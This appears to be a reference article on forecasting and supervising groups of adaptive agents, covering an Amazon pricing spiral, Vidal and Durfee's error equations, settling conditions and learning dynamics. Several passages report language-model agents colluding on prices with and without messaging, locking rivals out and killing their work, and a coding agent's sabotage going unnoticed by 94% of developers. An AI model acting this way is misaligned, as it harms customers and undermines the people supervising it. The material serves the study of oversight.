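# Predicting and Supervising Autonomous Agents That Adapt to One Another

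## Agents that adapt to one another, and the people who supervise them

An adaptive agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions and changes how it chooses them based on experience. When several of them share a market, a stretch of airspace or a codebase, the best action for one depends on what the others do, so a change in one agent can lead the rest to change too. Researchers and engineers study such groups in game theory, in multi-agent learning (the part of AI that deals with several programs learning at the same time) and in the design of teams of people and robots. Usually a person, the supervisor, is responsible for the group and must predict what the agents will do, watch them, and correct or stop them if necessary. Prediction is hard because the agents may also be predicting one another.

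### Two booksellers and a textbook

Programs can cause problems by reacting to each other even when none of them learns. In April 2011, a postdoc in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory looked on Amazon for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's out-of-print book on developmental biology. Two sellers offered new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91, while used copies started at $35.54.

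*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes reloading the book's Amazon page day after day until the pattern became clear. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

If bordeebook's price today is q, profnath moves to 0.9983q, and bordeebook then moves to 1.270589 × 0.9983q, or about 1.268q. Each daily cycle therefore raised both prices by about 27%, doubling them roughly every three days. Bordeebook's price was about $2.2 million when the postdoc found it. Eisen watched from April 8 to April 18, according to CNN, as quoted in January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011). Ten cycles multiply the starting price by 10.8, giving $23.7 million, and the listing peaked on April 18 at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping.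 The same arithmetic suggests that the prices had been rising unnoticed for about six weeks, since getting from an ordinary price of about $106 to $1.73 million takes some 41 daily cycles.

An auditor who read either program alone would have found an ordinary pricing rule. If the rival's price stayed at $100, profnath's program would settle at $99.83 and bordeebook's at $127.06. Eisen guessed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Bordeebook probably had no copy, trusted its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, and needed a margin to buy the book elsewhere if an order came in. Prices spiral upward whenever the two programs' multipliers have a product greater than 1. Because profnath undercut by 0.17%, any bordeebook markup above about 0.17% would have been enough, and a smaller one would have sent both prices slowly toward zero.

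On April 19 profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed it and reset it. Bordeebook's price then fell to $134.97, again 1.27059 times profnath's, so bordeebook's pricing rule was still running.

### Independent, reacting and learning agents

Most definitions of "agent" are loose. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, uses a popular one from Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings: a computer system with autonomy, social ability, reactivity and "pro-activeness", meaning roughly that it runs without step-by-step direction, deals with others, responds to its surroundings and takes initiative. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, identify agents that run on a large language model by a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats.

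An agent's *policy* is the rule that determines its next action, or the probabilities of its possible actions, from what it has observed. Profnath's policy can be written in one line. *Learning* is a change in the policy caused by experience. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for an agent, such as a seller's profit.

An *equilibrium* is a set of behaviours in which no agent gains by changing its own while the others keep theirs. Suppose two shops sell the same item, which costs each of them $10. 100 buyers go to whichever shop is cheaper, splitting evenly if the prices match. If both shops charge $15, each earns 50 × $5 = $250. A shop that cuts its price to $14.99 takes every buyer and earns $499, so both charging $15 is not an equilibrium. Both charging $10 is an equilibrium, because a shop that cut its price would lose money on every sale and one that raised it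 would sell nothing. Economists call this a Bertrand game.

With those words in place, it is possible to separate three situations that call for quite different forecasts.

Agents that work separately can still fail together. When AI agents search software for security flaws, each is usually assigned its own section of code, so if one misses a bug, the others' work is unaffected. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes one such run, in which separate agents found 21 vulnerabilities. A supervisor can forecast each of these agents separately and, if their choices are also statistically independent, multiply the probabilities. For example, two agents that each fail one time in ten will both fail one time in a hundred. But copies of one model in the same situation tend to make the same choice, good or bad, which makes the one-in-a-hundred estimate far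 too low. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on building a game, all from the same underlying model, 18 of them created a branch of the code with the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

**Some agents react by fixed rules.** The booksellers did, changing their prices every day under policies that stayed the same. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey of methods for predicting what other agents will do, gives a very similar textbook case, an agent that looks only at its most recent observation. Groups of such agents can behave absurdly, but an observer who has worked out the rules can forecast them extremely well. Eisen could have predicted the next day's price to five significant digits, and he thought about ways to exploit that.

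**Agents that also change their rules.** If bordeebook's program had lowered its markup after every week without a sale, and profnath's had responded by trying larger undercuts, Eisen's figure of 1.270589 would have been out of date within days. Each program would have been learning about a rival whose behaviour kept changing, which researchers call the moving-target problem.

Anthropic ran something close to this. It put between three and eight language-model agents into a Bertrand game, gave them identical wholesale prices and had each maximise its own profit. With a private channel for messages, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Anthropic then removed every direct channel, and they still matched one another's prices to the penny by way of a public listings board. The one-round calculation above would have led a supervisor to expect prices near cost.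 Over many rounds the calculation changes, because a seller that undercuts today can expect a cut in reply tomorrow, and high prices can then be an equilibrium too. So knowing that the agents will reach *some* equilibrium may not tell a supervisor much about which prices customers will pay. (All of these agents were Claude models, and Anthropic expects a mixed population to vary more.)

The line between reacting and learning is less clear than it looks in these examples. Albrecht and Stone note that the meaning of "changing behaviour" varies across the literature. Any learning program is also a fixed procedure applied to a growing history. Language-model agents make the distinction even harder to draw, since they can accumulate notes and memories while the model's parameters stay frozen. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command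 and Control*, point out that an agent with retained memory is a different thing to test from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change to it. For a supervisor, it is probably most useful to count an agent as adaptive if it will respond differently to the same situation next month than it does today, whatever is happening inside it.

### What a supervisor may want to predict

Albrecht and Stone define a model of another agent as a function that takes some of the observed history and returns a prediction about a property of interest. People who argue about whether a group of agents is "predictable" often have different properties in mind, so it helps to distinguish four.

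1. **A single action.** What will this agent do next? Tomorrow's price from profnath is an example. A supervisor needs this kind of forecast to step in before a particular mistake.

2. **The joint outcome.** What will all the agents' actions add up to? Anthropic gave three copies of the same model the job of moving one program into another language, assigned each a different target language, and left each unaware of the others. The agents locked one another out of accounts and wrote scripts to kill one another's work. Yet 98% of the runs with the model Mythos 5 ended in a truce, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. A supervisor could bet safely on a truce between copies of Mythos 5 with no idea which agent would lock out which. The reverse also happens. Richard and colleagues sketch a military planning system whose separate agents produce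 a workable supply plan, a sound strike option and a well-aimed plan for gathering intelligence, each of which assumes different force positions and timelines. Every part passes inspection, and the combined plan fails.

3. **An average over time.** How often, or how much, over many steps? In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents sharing a system of limited capacity flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million, or about one in 20,000. No single request would have looked alarming. One does have to pick an average that exists, though. The booksellers' average price depended entirely on how long one watched, since it never stopped climbing; their average growth per cycle was steady at 27%.

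4. **A bound that will not be crossed.** Will the price ever exceed some limit? Eisen observed that neither seller's program had a built-in sanity check, and The Markup, a news outlet, later suggested that price ceilings could prevent such extremes. Suppose bordeebook had capped its price at $200. Starting from $134.97, its program would have hit the cap on the second cycle and stayed there, with profnath at $199.66.

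The bound differs from the others because a supervisor can enforce it instead of estimating it. Bordeebook's $200 ceiling would have held whatever rule profnath used, even if profnath's program had been learning. But it would not have produced a sensible price, because $200 is several times what a used copy cost. A ceiling also doesn't help a supervisor tell whether sellers below it are competing or colluding.

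Supervisors need different forecasts depending on their task. A supervisor who must approve each action cannot rely on a forecast of the agents' average behavior. One who only has to keep losses under a limit may not need to know any individual action in advance, which makes the task much easier.

### What supervision consists of

A supervisor sets goals for the agents, monitors them, intervenes and stops them. Setting goals comes first, and the goals alone can cause trouble. In Anthropic's translation fight, each of the three agents was carrying out an instruction, and those instructions were incompatible before any agent acted.

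Most people think of supervision as monitoring, which takes a lot of reading. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study of programmers who run several AI coding sessions at once, cites Anthropic's figure that a single user task produces about 3,200 words of output. At an average adult reading speed of 238 words a minute, one agent's output for one task takes more than 13 minutes to read, so people understandably skim. The study also cites an experiment with over 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had slipped into their work.

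Intervening means changing an instruction, reassigning a task or taking over by hand. Reid and colleagues define oversight as requiring that the people responsible can see what agents are doing, interpret it and intervene. Seeing more does not necessarily make intervening easier. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that tracks parallel coding agents and tested it with 16 developers. Throughput on short tasks rose by 63%, and the developers handled an average of one more agent at peak. They did not report significantly more control, or more success in redirecting an agent that had gone off course. The study was small and relied on self-reported measures of control, but it gives reason to doubt that better displays alone will raise fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise at once.

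Stopping the agents is the last resort, and it depends on the rest of supervision. According to Richard and colleagues, effective supervision requires a usable mental picture of the system's present state, its likely next actions and the limits of its competence, together with the authority to intervene and enough time to do so before harm follows. When the agents adapt, what the operator learned in training describes an earlier version of them, so the picture needs constant updating. Operators also watch a system less closely as it becomes more reliable in routine operation, and they are less prepared when something goes wrong. The booksellers had the authority and time to intervene, but they were not watching.

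### Where such groups operate now

Markets were an early setting in which automated agents adapted to one another. Researchers at Northeastern University tracked more than 16,000 items on Amazon for a 2016 study. According to The Markup's account of it, sellers with pricing programs changed their prices tens or even hundreds of times a day as they competed to be the default offer. At that rate, a spiral that raises prices 27% per round would take hours instead of the weeks it took with the textbook.

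Robot groups are moving out of trials. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a cargo-drone system in which an operator marks an area on a map, software computes collision-free routes for the whole group, and the operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the United States is developing software for one person to direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. Sharing an operator doesn't make drones adaptive, and when software plans all the routes together, the drones may have little to work out about each other. The American company Shield AI has gone further. In an Oklahoma test described in InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026), its software took the behaviour of the other aircraft into account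 and reassigned targets between drones in flight, without human intervention. The software was reacting to the other aircraft, though it need not have been learning from them.

Language-model agents have changed fastest, above all in programming. Most of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed ran two to four sessions at a time, most commonly three. *Multiagent coding is the future* (Kalzumeus, 2026) is by a consultant who used to manage two or three sessions and now works with an in-house tool at a hedge fund that runs anywhere from two to more than 100 copies of Claude, which can talk to each other. Lin (2026) reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that hundreds of agents working on one codebase at the coding company Cursor went from 1,000 commits (saved changes) per hour earlier in the year to a peak of around 1,000 per second, a pace at which no person reviews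 changes. Lin also describes failures that human teams rarely have, such as two planning agents, unaware of each other, building the same component in different ways.

These cases are not typical. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, banks, online marketplaces and start-ups, and found that in mid-2026 few organisations deliberately connected their agents to one another, with coding the main exception. Agents can still affect one another through the documents, calendars and codebases they share, as the booksellers' programs did through a public price list. Sharing these resources is enough to start a loop. Blockchain News, summarising Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), warns that agents can keep responding to each other's updates without converging, using computing power until a time budget or another stopping rule halts them.

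## Estimating how much each agent's learning disturbs the others

Agents that share a price list or a codebase can disturb one another as rarely as once a year or as often as every step. A supervisor can forecast each agent more or less on its own if a change in one rarely alters what is best for the rest, but if it often does, the agents may spend all their time correcting for each other's corrections. In *Predicting the Expected Behavior of Agents that Learn About Agents*, Vidal and Durfee (2002) use a handful of probabilities to distinguish these cases. Their assumptions are strong, but their framework is probably the easiest way to see what a supervisor would need to measure.

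### A target that moves

When several agents learn at once, the best behavior for each can change as the others learn. This is the moving-target problem, which Vidal and Durfee have called the "moving target function problem" since 1998. A program learning to read handwriting doesn't face it, because the correct reading of a digit stays the same throughout training. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) illustrates the problem with rock-paper-scissors. While agent A always plays rock, agent B should always play paper, but paper stops being the right answer once A learns to play something else.

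Language-model agents have the same problem. In *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (2026), several agents bid in a sealed auction while each rewrites its own skill library. When one agent earns more after a rewrite, it is hard to tell whether that is because its rewrite was good or because the others' were bad.

To quantify this, Vidal and Durfee define two functions for each agent. The *decision function* is the agent's policy. The *target function* specifies the action it should take in each situation, given what all the other agents currently do. The agent never sees its target function and has to infer it from payoffs. The agent's *error* is the probability that the two functions give different actions in a randomly chosen situation. For example, an agent that picks the wrong action in three of ten equally likely situations has an error of 0.3.

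At each step all the agents see the situation, act at the same moment, receive their payoffs and learn. Three rates describe the learning:

- The **change rate** c is the probability that an agent changes a wrong action to something else, right or wrong.
- The **learning rate** l is the probability that it changes a wrong action to the right one. It can't be higher than c, and with only two actions the two rates are equal. (Machine-learning engineers use "learning rate" for something else, the size of a training step.)
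- The **retention rate** r is the probability that it keeps an action that was right.

Two more quantities describe the group. *Volatility*, v, is the probability that an agent's best action changes from one step to the next. The *impact* of one agent on another is the probability that a change in the first agent's behaviour changes the second's best action. The framework is called CLRI, after the initials of change, learning, retention and impact.

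### The error equation

Write e for an agent's present error and A for the number of actions it can choose from. Vidal and Durfee's equation (20) is then:

next error = (1 − r) + v × (A×r − 1)/(A − 1) + e × [r − l + v × (A×(l − r) + l − c)/(A − 1)]

The first term, 1 − r, is forgetting, where the agent drops a correct action. The second term is the error added by a moving target, when a correct action becomes wrong while the agent sticks to it. The square bracket determines how much of the present error carries over to the next step. Learning reduces this through r − l. The last piece is a correction, normally negative, because the second term also counted actions that were already wrong. A moving target can't make those actions any more wrong, and it occasionally makes them correct.

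With perfect retention and many possible actions, the equation comes close to something much simpler:

next error = v + (1 − v) × (1 − l) × e

An agent will be wrong next time if its target moves, or if the target stays put but the agent was wrong and failed to learn.

Vidal and Durfee work through an agent with 20 actions, a volatility of 0.2, a change rate of 1, a learning rate of 0.3 and a retention rate of 1. Equation (20) becomes next error = 0.2 + 0.545 × current error. The agent starts by guessing at random, which makes it wrong 95% of the time. Its error then falls to 0.72, 0.59, 0.52 and 0.48, and levels off at about 0.44, because 0.2 + 0.545 × 0.44 is 0.44 again. With a fixed target, the same agent would get its error below 1% in 13 steps. So an agent can learn well and never forget, and still be wrong almost half the time for as long as anyone cares to watch. (The published algebra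 seems to contain a small slip. Redoing it gives a final error of 0.447 instead of 0.440, and nothing below depends on the difference.)

The trouble with equation (20) is that a supervisor rarely knows v. As Vidal, in *Learning in Multiagent Systems*, points out, one can usually calculate volatility only by running the system. Vidal and Durfee therefore build it up from the behaviour of the other agents. Agent j changes what it does in a given situation with probability

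c × e + (1 − r) × (1 − e)

using j's own rates and error. It either changes a wrong action or drops a right one. Multiplying this by j's impact on agent i gives the probability that j moves i's target. The volatility i faces is the probability that at least one of the others does so, which is equation (26):

volatility of i = 1 − the product, over all other agents j, of (1 − impact of j on i × probability that j changes)

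For example, if two other agents each change half the time and each has an impact of 0.2, agent i's volatility is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.19.

An agent with a large error changes its behaviour often. This moves the other agents' targets, which raises their errors and makes them change more often too, in a feedback loop. Fast learning can therefore backfire. Vidal describes agents that raise everyone else's volatility by learning quickly, so the others have to learn faster to keep up, which makes the first agents' volatility rise in turn. A theorem in *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems* (2025) traces the instability an agent faces to how widely rewards can vary and to the sum of the shifts in the other agents' policies, which means that many small shifts can do as much harm as one large shift.

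### Two fast learners that swap mistakes for ever

In Vidal and Durfee's matching game, two agents succeed only when they choose the same action. Suppose the first plays left and the second plays right, and all their rates are 1, so each corrects every mistake immediately. Each switches to the action it should have played, so the first now plays right and the second plays left. They keep switching in this way, and their error never changes.

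If the second agent keeps behaving this way but the first changes only some of its wrong actions, the next error is the first agent's change rate times the current error. A change rate of 0.5 halves the mismatches at every step, and a rate of 0 eliminates them after one step, so the first agent does best by not learning at all.

Vidal gives a variant in which the agents do better by choosing *different* actions. Each agent counts the other's past choices and picks the best response to the more frequent one. If their counts start out identical, both choose A, then both choose B, and so on, and they get the worst possible payoff every time. Over many rounds each agent plays A half the time, as in an equilibrium where both choose at random, so a supervisor who tracked only the averages would see nothing wrong. Vidal mentions occasional random actions as a common way out of such loops.

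*Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey of how developers train AI agents and their tools, warns of a similar problem when an agent and its tools both learn. They may enter a "Red Queen" regime, in which each keeps adjusting to the other's latest change without performing better. According to the survey, almost all current methods avoid this by freezing one side while the other learns.

### A test for whether errors die out

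Vidal and Durfee plot the final error of two agents against their impacts and find a fairly abrupt boundary between pairs whose errors vanish and pairs whose errors persist. They don't give a formula for the boundary, but one follows from equations (20) and (26). The derivation and the numbers in this subsection are this reference's own.

Take N identical agents that never drop a right action. When errors are small, each agent changes its behaviour with probability c × e, and each of the other N − 1 agents can move a given agent's target. Volatility is then roughly (N − 1) × impact × c × e. Putting this into equation (20) and dropping terms in e², which are tiny, leaves

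next error ≈ e × [1 − l + (N − 1) × impact × c]

Small errors die out only if the bracket is below 1, which means

**(N − 1) × impact × change rate < learning rate**

Mistakes can spread through a group of agents like an infection. With a learning rate of 0.2, a mistake lasts five steps on average. With a change rate of 1, the agent tries something new at each of those steps. If the impact is 0.02, each new attempt has a 2% chance of causing a mistake in each of the other agents. In a group of ten, one mistake therefore causes 5 × 9 × 0.02 = 0.9 new mistakes, so the mistakes eventually die out. In a group of twelve, it causes 1.1, so they keep spreading.

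In iterations of the full equations with 20 actions, twelve agents end up wrong just under 10% of the time, twenty about half the time, and a hundred about 90% of the time, even though nothing about any individual agent changes. A supervisor who tested a group of ten and then scaled it up to twenty or more could find the agents wrong far more often than the test suggested.

The ten agents aren't especially safe either. Their errors take about 34 steps to halve, and they react strongly to outside events, which Vidal and Durfee leave out. Suppose an outside event changes each agent's best action once every thousand steps. An agent working alone would be wrong about 0.5% of the time, but each of the ten would be wrong about 4% of the time, because every event sets off a long chain of adjustments. So it matters how far below the threshold a group is.

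For two different agents to settle, impact × change rate in one direction, multiplied by impact × change rate in the other, must be less than the product of their learning rates. If one agent has no impact on the other, the pair always settles, because the undisturbed agent finds its best behaviour first and the other can then find its own. Vidal and Durfee's plot also shows errors vanishing when either impact is low.

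### How well the forecasts have done

Vidal and Durfee tested their equations on a simulated market with one buyer and two sellers. The buyer always takes the lower price, but the sellers don't know this. Each seller picks one of 20 prices and learns from its profits. The researchers kept one seller's settings fixed and made its rival learn faster by increasing the weight it put on recent payoffs. They tracked the first seller's error, averaged over 100 runs.

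That error started at about 0.5. With a slow rival it fell steadily, and with a faster one it rose before it fell. It ended very close to zero, as prices approached the sellers' costs. The predicted curves have the same shapes, apart from a delay at the start that Vidal and Durfee attribute to the sellers' early random exploration. The temporary rise is of interest to a supervisor because an agent that nobody had touched got worse when its neighbour changed.

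This is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because Vidal and Durfee found the learning and change rates by trying values until the curves fitted. They worked out only the other two parameters independently, taking the retention rate from the learning method and the impact, 0.17, from a rough calculation of how often a rival's new price would undercut a seller's best one. The learning and change rates were both 0.005 for the slow rival, 0.04 and 0.4 for a faster one, and 0.055 and 0.8 for the fastest. All three pairs pass the two-agent test above, as they should, but they were chosen to match a market that settled. Vidal and Durfee admit they have no formal way to get these rates from a learning program's settings. A more convincing test would fit the rates on two sellers and then use them to predict what happens with five.

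Vidal and Durfee also compared the equations with an older experiment by Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz, in which 100 agents met in random pairs and tried to agree on one of two actions. They set the impact at 1/99 because each agent wants to match its partner but meets only one of the 99 others at a time. With one more fitted constant, their predicted error stays within 0.05 of the experimental error.

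This group is exactly on the boundary of the settling test, because 99 × 1/99 × c equals c, and c equals l when there are two actions. At the boundary, the outcome depends on the neglected e² terms, which in this case shrink the errors, but very slowly. This fits a result that surprised Shoham and Tennenholtz, who found that more groups failed to agree within 1,600 rounds when agents had to wait longer before each update. On the curve that Vidal and Durfee fit to the data, failures rise from 5% with no delay to 25% with a delay of 200 rounds.

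We can use learning theory to put a lower bound on an agent's learning rate without fitting it. The theory lets us estimate how many examples, m, the agent needs to get its error below a chosen level when its target is fixed and it forgets nothing. Its learning rate must then be at least 1 − (chosen error / starting error)^(1/m). For an agent with 20 actions in each of ten situations, and an error under 10% with 95% confidence, the standard formula gives an m of about 330, and so a learning rate of at least 0.007. This bound is safe but so loose that almost any group would fail the settling test with it.

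### What the framework leaves out

The equations assume that whether one agent is right is independent of whether another is. That is reasonable for sellers who each guess at what a buyer wants, but false in the matching game, where the agents are always right together or wrong together. When each agent's impact on the other is 1, the simplified equations predict that both end up wrong all the time, yet learners in such games can reach an equilibrium and stop making mistakes. Copies of one language model are also likely to break the assumption, since they tend to make the same choice at the same moment. Equation (26) also assumes that two agents' changes never cancel out. The settling test is therefore a poor guide to tightly coordinated teams, though it can be used for loosely connected groups.

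The framework also assumes that each new situation comes from a fixed distribution, whatever the agents did last time. The two Amazon booksellers violated this assumption, because each one's situation was the price the other had just set. Their pricing rules never changed, so their change rates and the volatility in equation (26) were zero, even though their prices rose 27% a day. For the same reason, the framework would miss chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially under fixed rules.

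The framework also treats every action as either right or wrong. A price one cent too high counts as just as wrong as one a hundred dollars too high, and if two actions are equally good, the user has to declare one of them wrong.

Finally, the forecast predicts only how often agents err, not which actions they take. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, agents that could not message each other still matched prices to the penny. If those high prices were an equilibrium, every agent's error was zero, just as it would have been with prices at cost, so a supervisor worried about collusion would learn nothing from the error rate. Vidal and Durfee accept this limitation and recommend building and running the actual agents to find out which behaviours will emerge.

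### Measuring impact by changing one agent

Impact is the quantity in the settling test that belongs to the group, and a supervisor can't get it by studying agents one at a time. Vidal and Durfee say that it is sometimes trivial to calculate and sometimes takes extensive simulation. Their definition suggests an experiment:

1. Pause all learning and save a copy of the whole group.
2. In a range of situations, find each agent's best action by trying the alternatives while the others keep their current behaviour.
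3. Replace one agent with a version that has learned for another week, and note the situations in which it now acts differently.
4. In those situations, find the other agents' best actions again and count how many have changed.
5. Repeat the whole thing without replacing anyone, to see how many "changes" are just noise.

The replacement should be a change the agent would really make, since an arbitrary one could have a quite different impact. Being 95% confident that an impact is below 0.02 takes about 150 independent trials in which nothing changes, and ten agents form 90 ordered pairs. The settling test, however, needs only the average number of other agents that one change disturbs, so each replacement in a group of ten yields nine observations at once.

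*A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) defines the influence on an agent as a probability distribution over the outside variables that directly affect its part of the problem, and shows that the agent needs to know nothing else about the others to compute its best response. If a seller faces a buyer who always takes the cheapest offer, the only such variable is the lowest rival price, so a rival that changes its pricing rule without ever changing the lowest price has no effect on the seller's best response.

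Reading the logs would take less work than experimenting. *On the Detection of Mutual Influences and Their Consideration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used statistical measures to detect which smart cameras affected each other. Cameras that took the detected neighbours' settings into account clearly outperformed cameras that learned alone, although two of the measures did especially badly in one test. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) does something similar with language-model agents, treating each executed action as an experiment and matching it to later events elsewhere in the system. This can produce a useful list of possible influences. But an agent chooses its actions in response to circumstances that may also have affected the other agents. If two copies of one model reacted to the same news, for example, one would appear to have influenced the other.

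### Have researchers done this with language models?

No published work seems to report an impact in Vidal and Durfee's sense for language-model agents, but a few experiments have deliberately changed one agent and recorded what the others did.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) comes closest. Two agents running on Google's Gemini Pro played a Cournot game, in which each chose how much to produce and a larger total lowered the price for both. An agent that produces x while the other produces y earns 15x − x(x + y), so its best output for a single round is (15 − y)/2. Over several rounds the agents settled at 3.75 each, which maximises their joint profit. The researchers then forced one agent up to 5.625, and the other went from 3.75 to 5.0.

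Anyone can calculate from the public payoff formula that the second agent's best one-round output fell from 5.625 to about 4.69. When the researchers cut the forced output to 2.5, the second agent lowered its output back to 3.75, while its best one-round output rose to 6.25. Yao and colleagues interpret the agent's moves as retaliation followed by forgiveness, which may well raise its payoff over many rounds. But a supervisor who used the agent's behaviour to infer how its best one-round output had changed would have got the direction wrong both times, so step 4 above measures best actions instead of observed ones.

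The same game exposes a problem with the definition of impact. Output can take any value, and the slightest change in y alters the best x, so the impact is 1 however harmless the change. Measuring how *far* the best behaviour moves is more useful here. Shi, Shishika and Wang (2026), in *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity*, call this policy sensitivity and calculate it as −M/H. H is the curvature of an agent's payoff as its own policy varies, and M is how much the slope of that payoff shifts when the other agent's policy changes. (For policies with many parameters, both are matrices.) In the Cournot game H is −2 and M is −1, so the sensitivity is −½, meaning each extra unit from one agent lowers the other's best output by half a unit.

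Shi and colleagues tried this in a simulated chase on a 20 × 20 grid, where two attackers try to get past a defender. They changed how much the defender relied on its guess about which attacker held a key, then used the sensitivity to adjust the attackers' policy before the attackers had practiced against the new defender. Across six such changes, the attackers' average return was 0.21 to 0.66 higher than with the old policy. The method requires a model of how the environment responds to every action, which a supervisor of language-model agents is unlikely to have.

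The learning rate is easier to estimate, by changing an agent's opponent and timing the agent's recovery. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) switched an opponent's strategy partway through a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating. The language model took an average of 3.7 rounds to recover, compared with 5.4 for ten human volunteers. If the model's chance of recovering was the same in every round, that corresponds to a learning rate of about 0.27. Relying on this number would be unwise because the study is small and, according to its introduction, models adapt more slowly than people, which contradicts its results table.

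In *TeamTR*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three language models to solve problems as a team by taking turns in a shared conversation. They then replaced the smallest model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, with a newer one that had 8 billion. The team's score on a mathematics competition immediately dropped by 18%, presumably because the agents were no longer adapted to one another. First adjusting the new model on 500 sample conversations from the existing team removed most of the drop. They tested only one swap and measured the whole team's score, so the result doesn't give the impact of any one agent on another, but it suggests that the impacts in such a team are far from negligible.

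Xie and colleagues also found that measurements of a team go out of date faster in larger teams. Developers often update agents one after another, using conversations recorded before the first update. By the time they reach the third agent, those recordings predate two updates. Over a team of n agents, the missed updates add up to 0 + 1 + ... + (n − 1), which grows roughly with the square of n. In the experiments, the mismatch between old and fresh recordings grew roughly as n^1.94, so doubling the team nearly quadrupled it. Making new recordings after every update and limiting the size of each update reduced the exponent to 1.07. With eight agents, this method reached 87.9% accuracy on a mathematics test, compared with 58.7% using the old recordings. A supervisor's estimates of impact would presumably go out of date in the same way and need repeating after each update to any agent.

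## Judging whether the group will settle, and how far ahead it can be forecast

A supervisor can use the settling test to judge whether small errors in a group of learners die out, but not to predict what the group will do if they don't. A group that never settles may repeat the same cycle forever, and a supervisor who has recognised the cycle can forecast the group's behaviour about as well as that of a group at rest. But the group may also wander without ever repeating itself, in which case every forecast of individual actions eventually fails.

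### Four long-run patterns

Learning has reached a *fixed point* when further experience no longer changes any agent's policy. The policy may still be random, so an agent at a fixed point can keep mixing its actions in constant proportions. The relevant measure in a log is therefore how often each agent takes each action over a stretch of rounds.

| Pattern | Action frequencies in the log | If the group starts again from a slightly different point |
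|---|---|---|
| One fixed point | They level off | They level off at the same values |
| Several fixed points | They level off | They may level off somewhere else |
| Cycle | They rise and fall in a repeating sequence | The same sequence returns, perhaps earlier or later |
| Chaos | They keep changing and never repeat | They match at first, then lose all resemblance |

A supervisor can't tell the first two patterns apart from one log, and has to run the group again from other starting points. Cycles and chaos are also easy to confuse. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) reports cycles so long that they could be distinguished from chaos only in very long simulations. Some of the simulated groups looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly collapsed to a fixed point.

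It's a little easier to tell whether a group whose agents randomize their actions has settled at all. An agent's move ten rounds ago helps predict its current move if the group is cycling, but not if it has settled. *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) therefore suggests checking how quickly the correlation between an agent's present and past moves fades.

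### A learning rule with two settings

Most of this research uses versions of one rule, *experience-weighted attraction*, which Camerer and Ho developed to describe how people learn in laboratory games. In its simplified form, an agent keeps a score for every action and updates all the scores each round:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + what the action would have earned this round

It then chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × score). The *intensity of choice* β measures how strongly the agent responds to differences in scores, and at β = 0 it ignores the scores. The *memory loss* α runs from 0, where the agent weighs its whole history equally, to 1, where only the last round counts.

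If one of two actions always earns 1 more per round than the other, the gap between their scores levels off at 1/α. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the gap is 10 and the agent picks the better action 62% of the time. Lowering α to 0.01 widens the gap to 100, and the agent then picks the better action 99% of the time. As long as both settings are small, the ratio α/β determines the long-run behaviour, with a low ratio meaning long memories and strong responses.

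The 62% agent has settled, but it isn't at an equilibrium, since it would gain by always taking the better action. So the fact that a group has stopped changing doesn't show that its members have found their best behaviour. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* points out that agents can also be playing a game without knowing it. Even if they see only their own rewards, those rewards depend on what the others do.

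### Chaos in small games and large ones

Two learners can behave chaotically even in a game as simple as rock-paper-scissors. When learners with perfect memories play the ordinary game, their probabilities of playing each move circle around the equilibrium of one third. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer slightly changed the payoffs for ties. Some starting points then lead to chaos, however small the change, according to *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023). Other starting points don't, and the two kinds are so finely mixed that, according to *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007), nobody can predict which behaviour an arbitrary start will produce.

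Pangallo and colleagues found chaos in games where each player has only two actions. Their typical case resembles matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Whatever the coins show, one player wants to turn theirs over, so the best replies form a loop. Agents that respond quickly keep going round this loop and never reach the equilibrium. The chaos in such small games stays close to a regular cycle, which an observer could use to forecast play.

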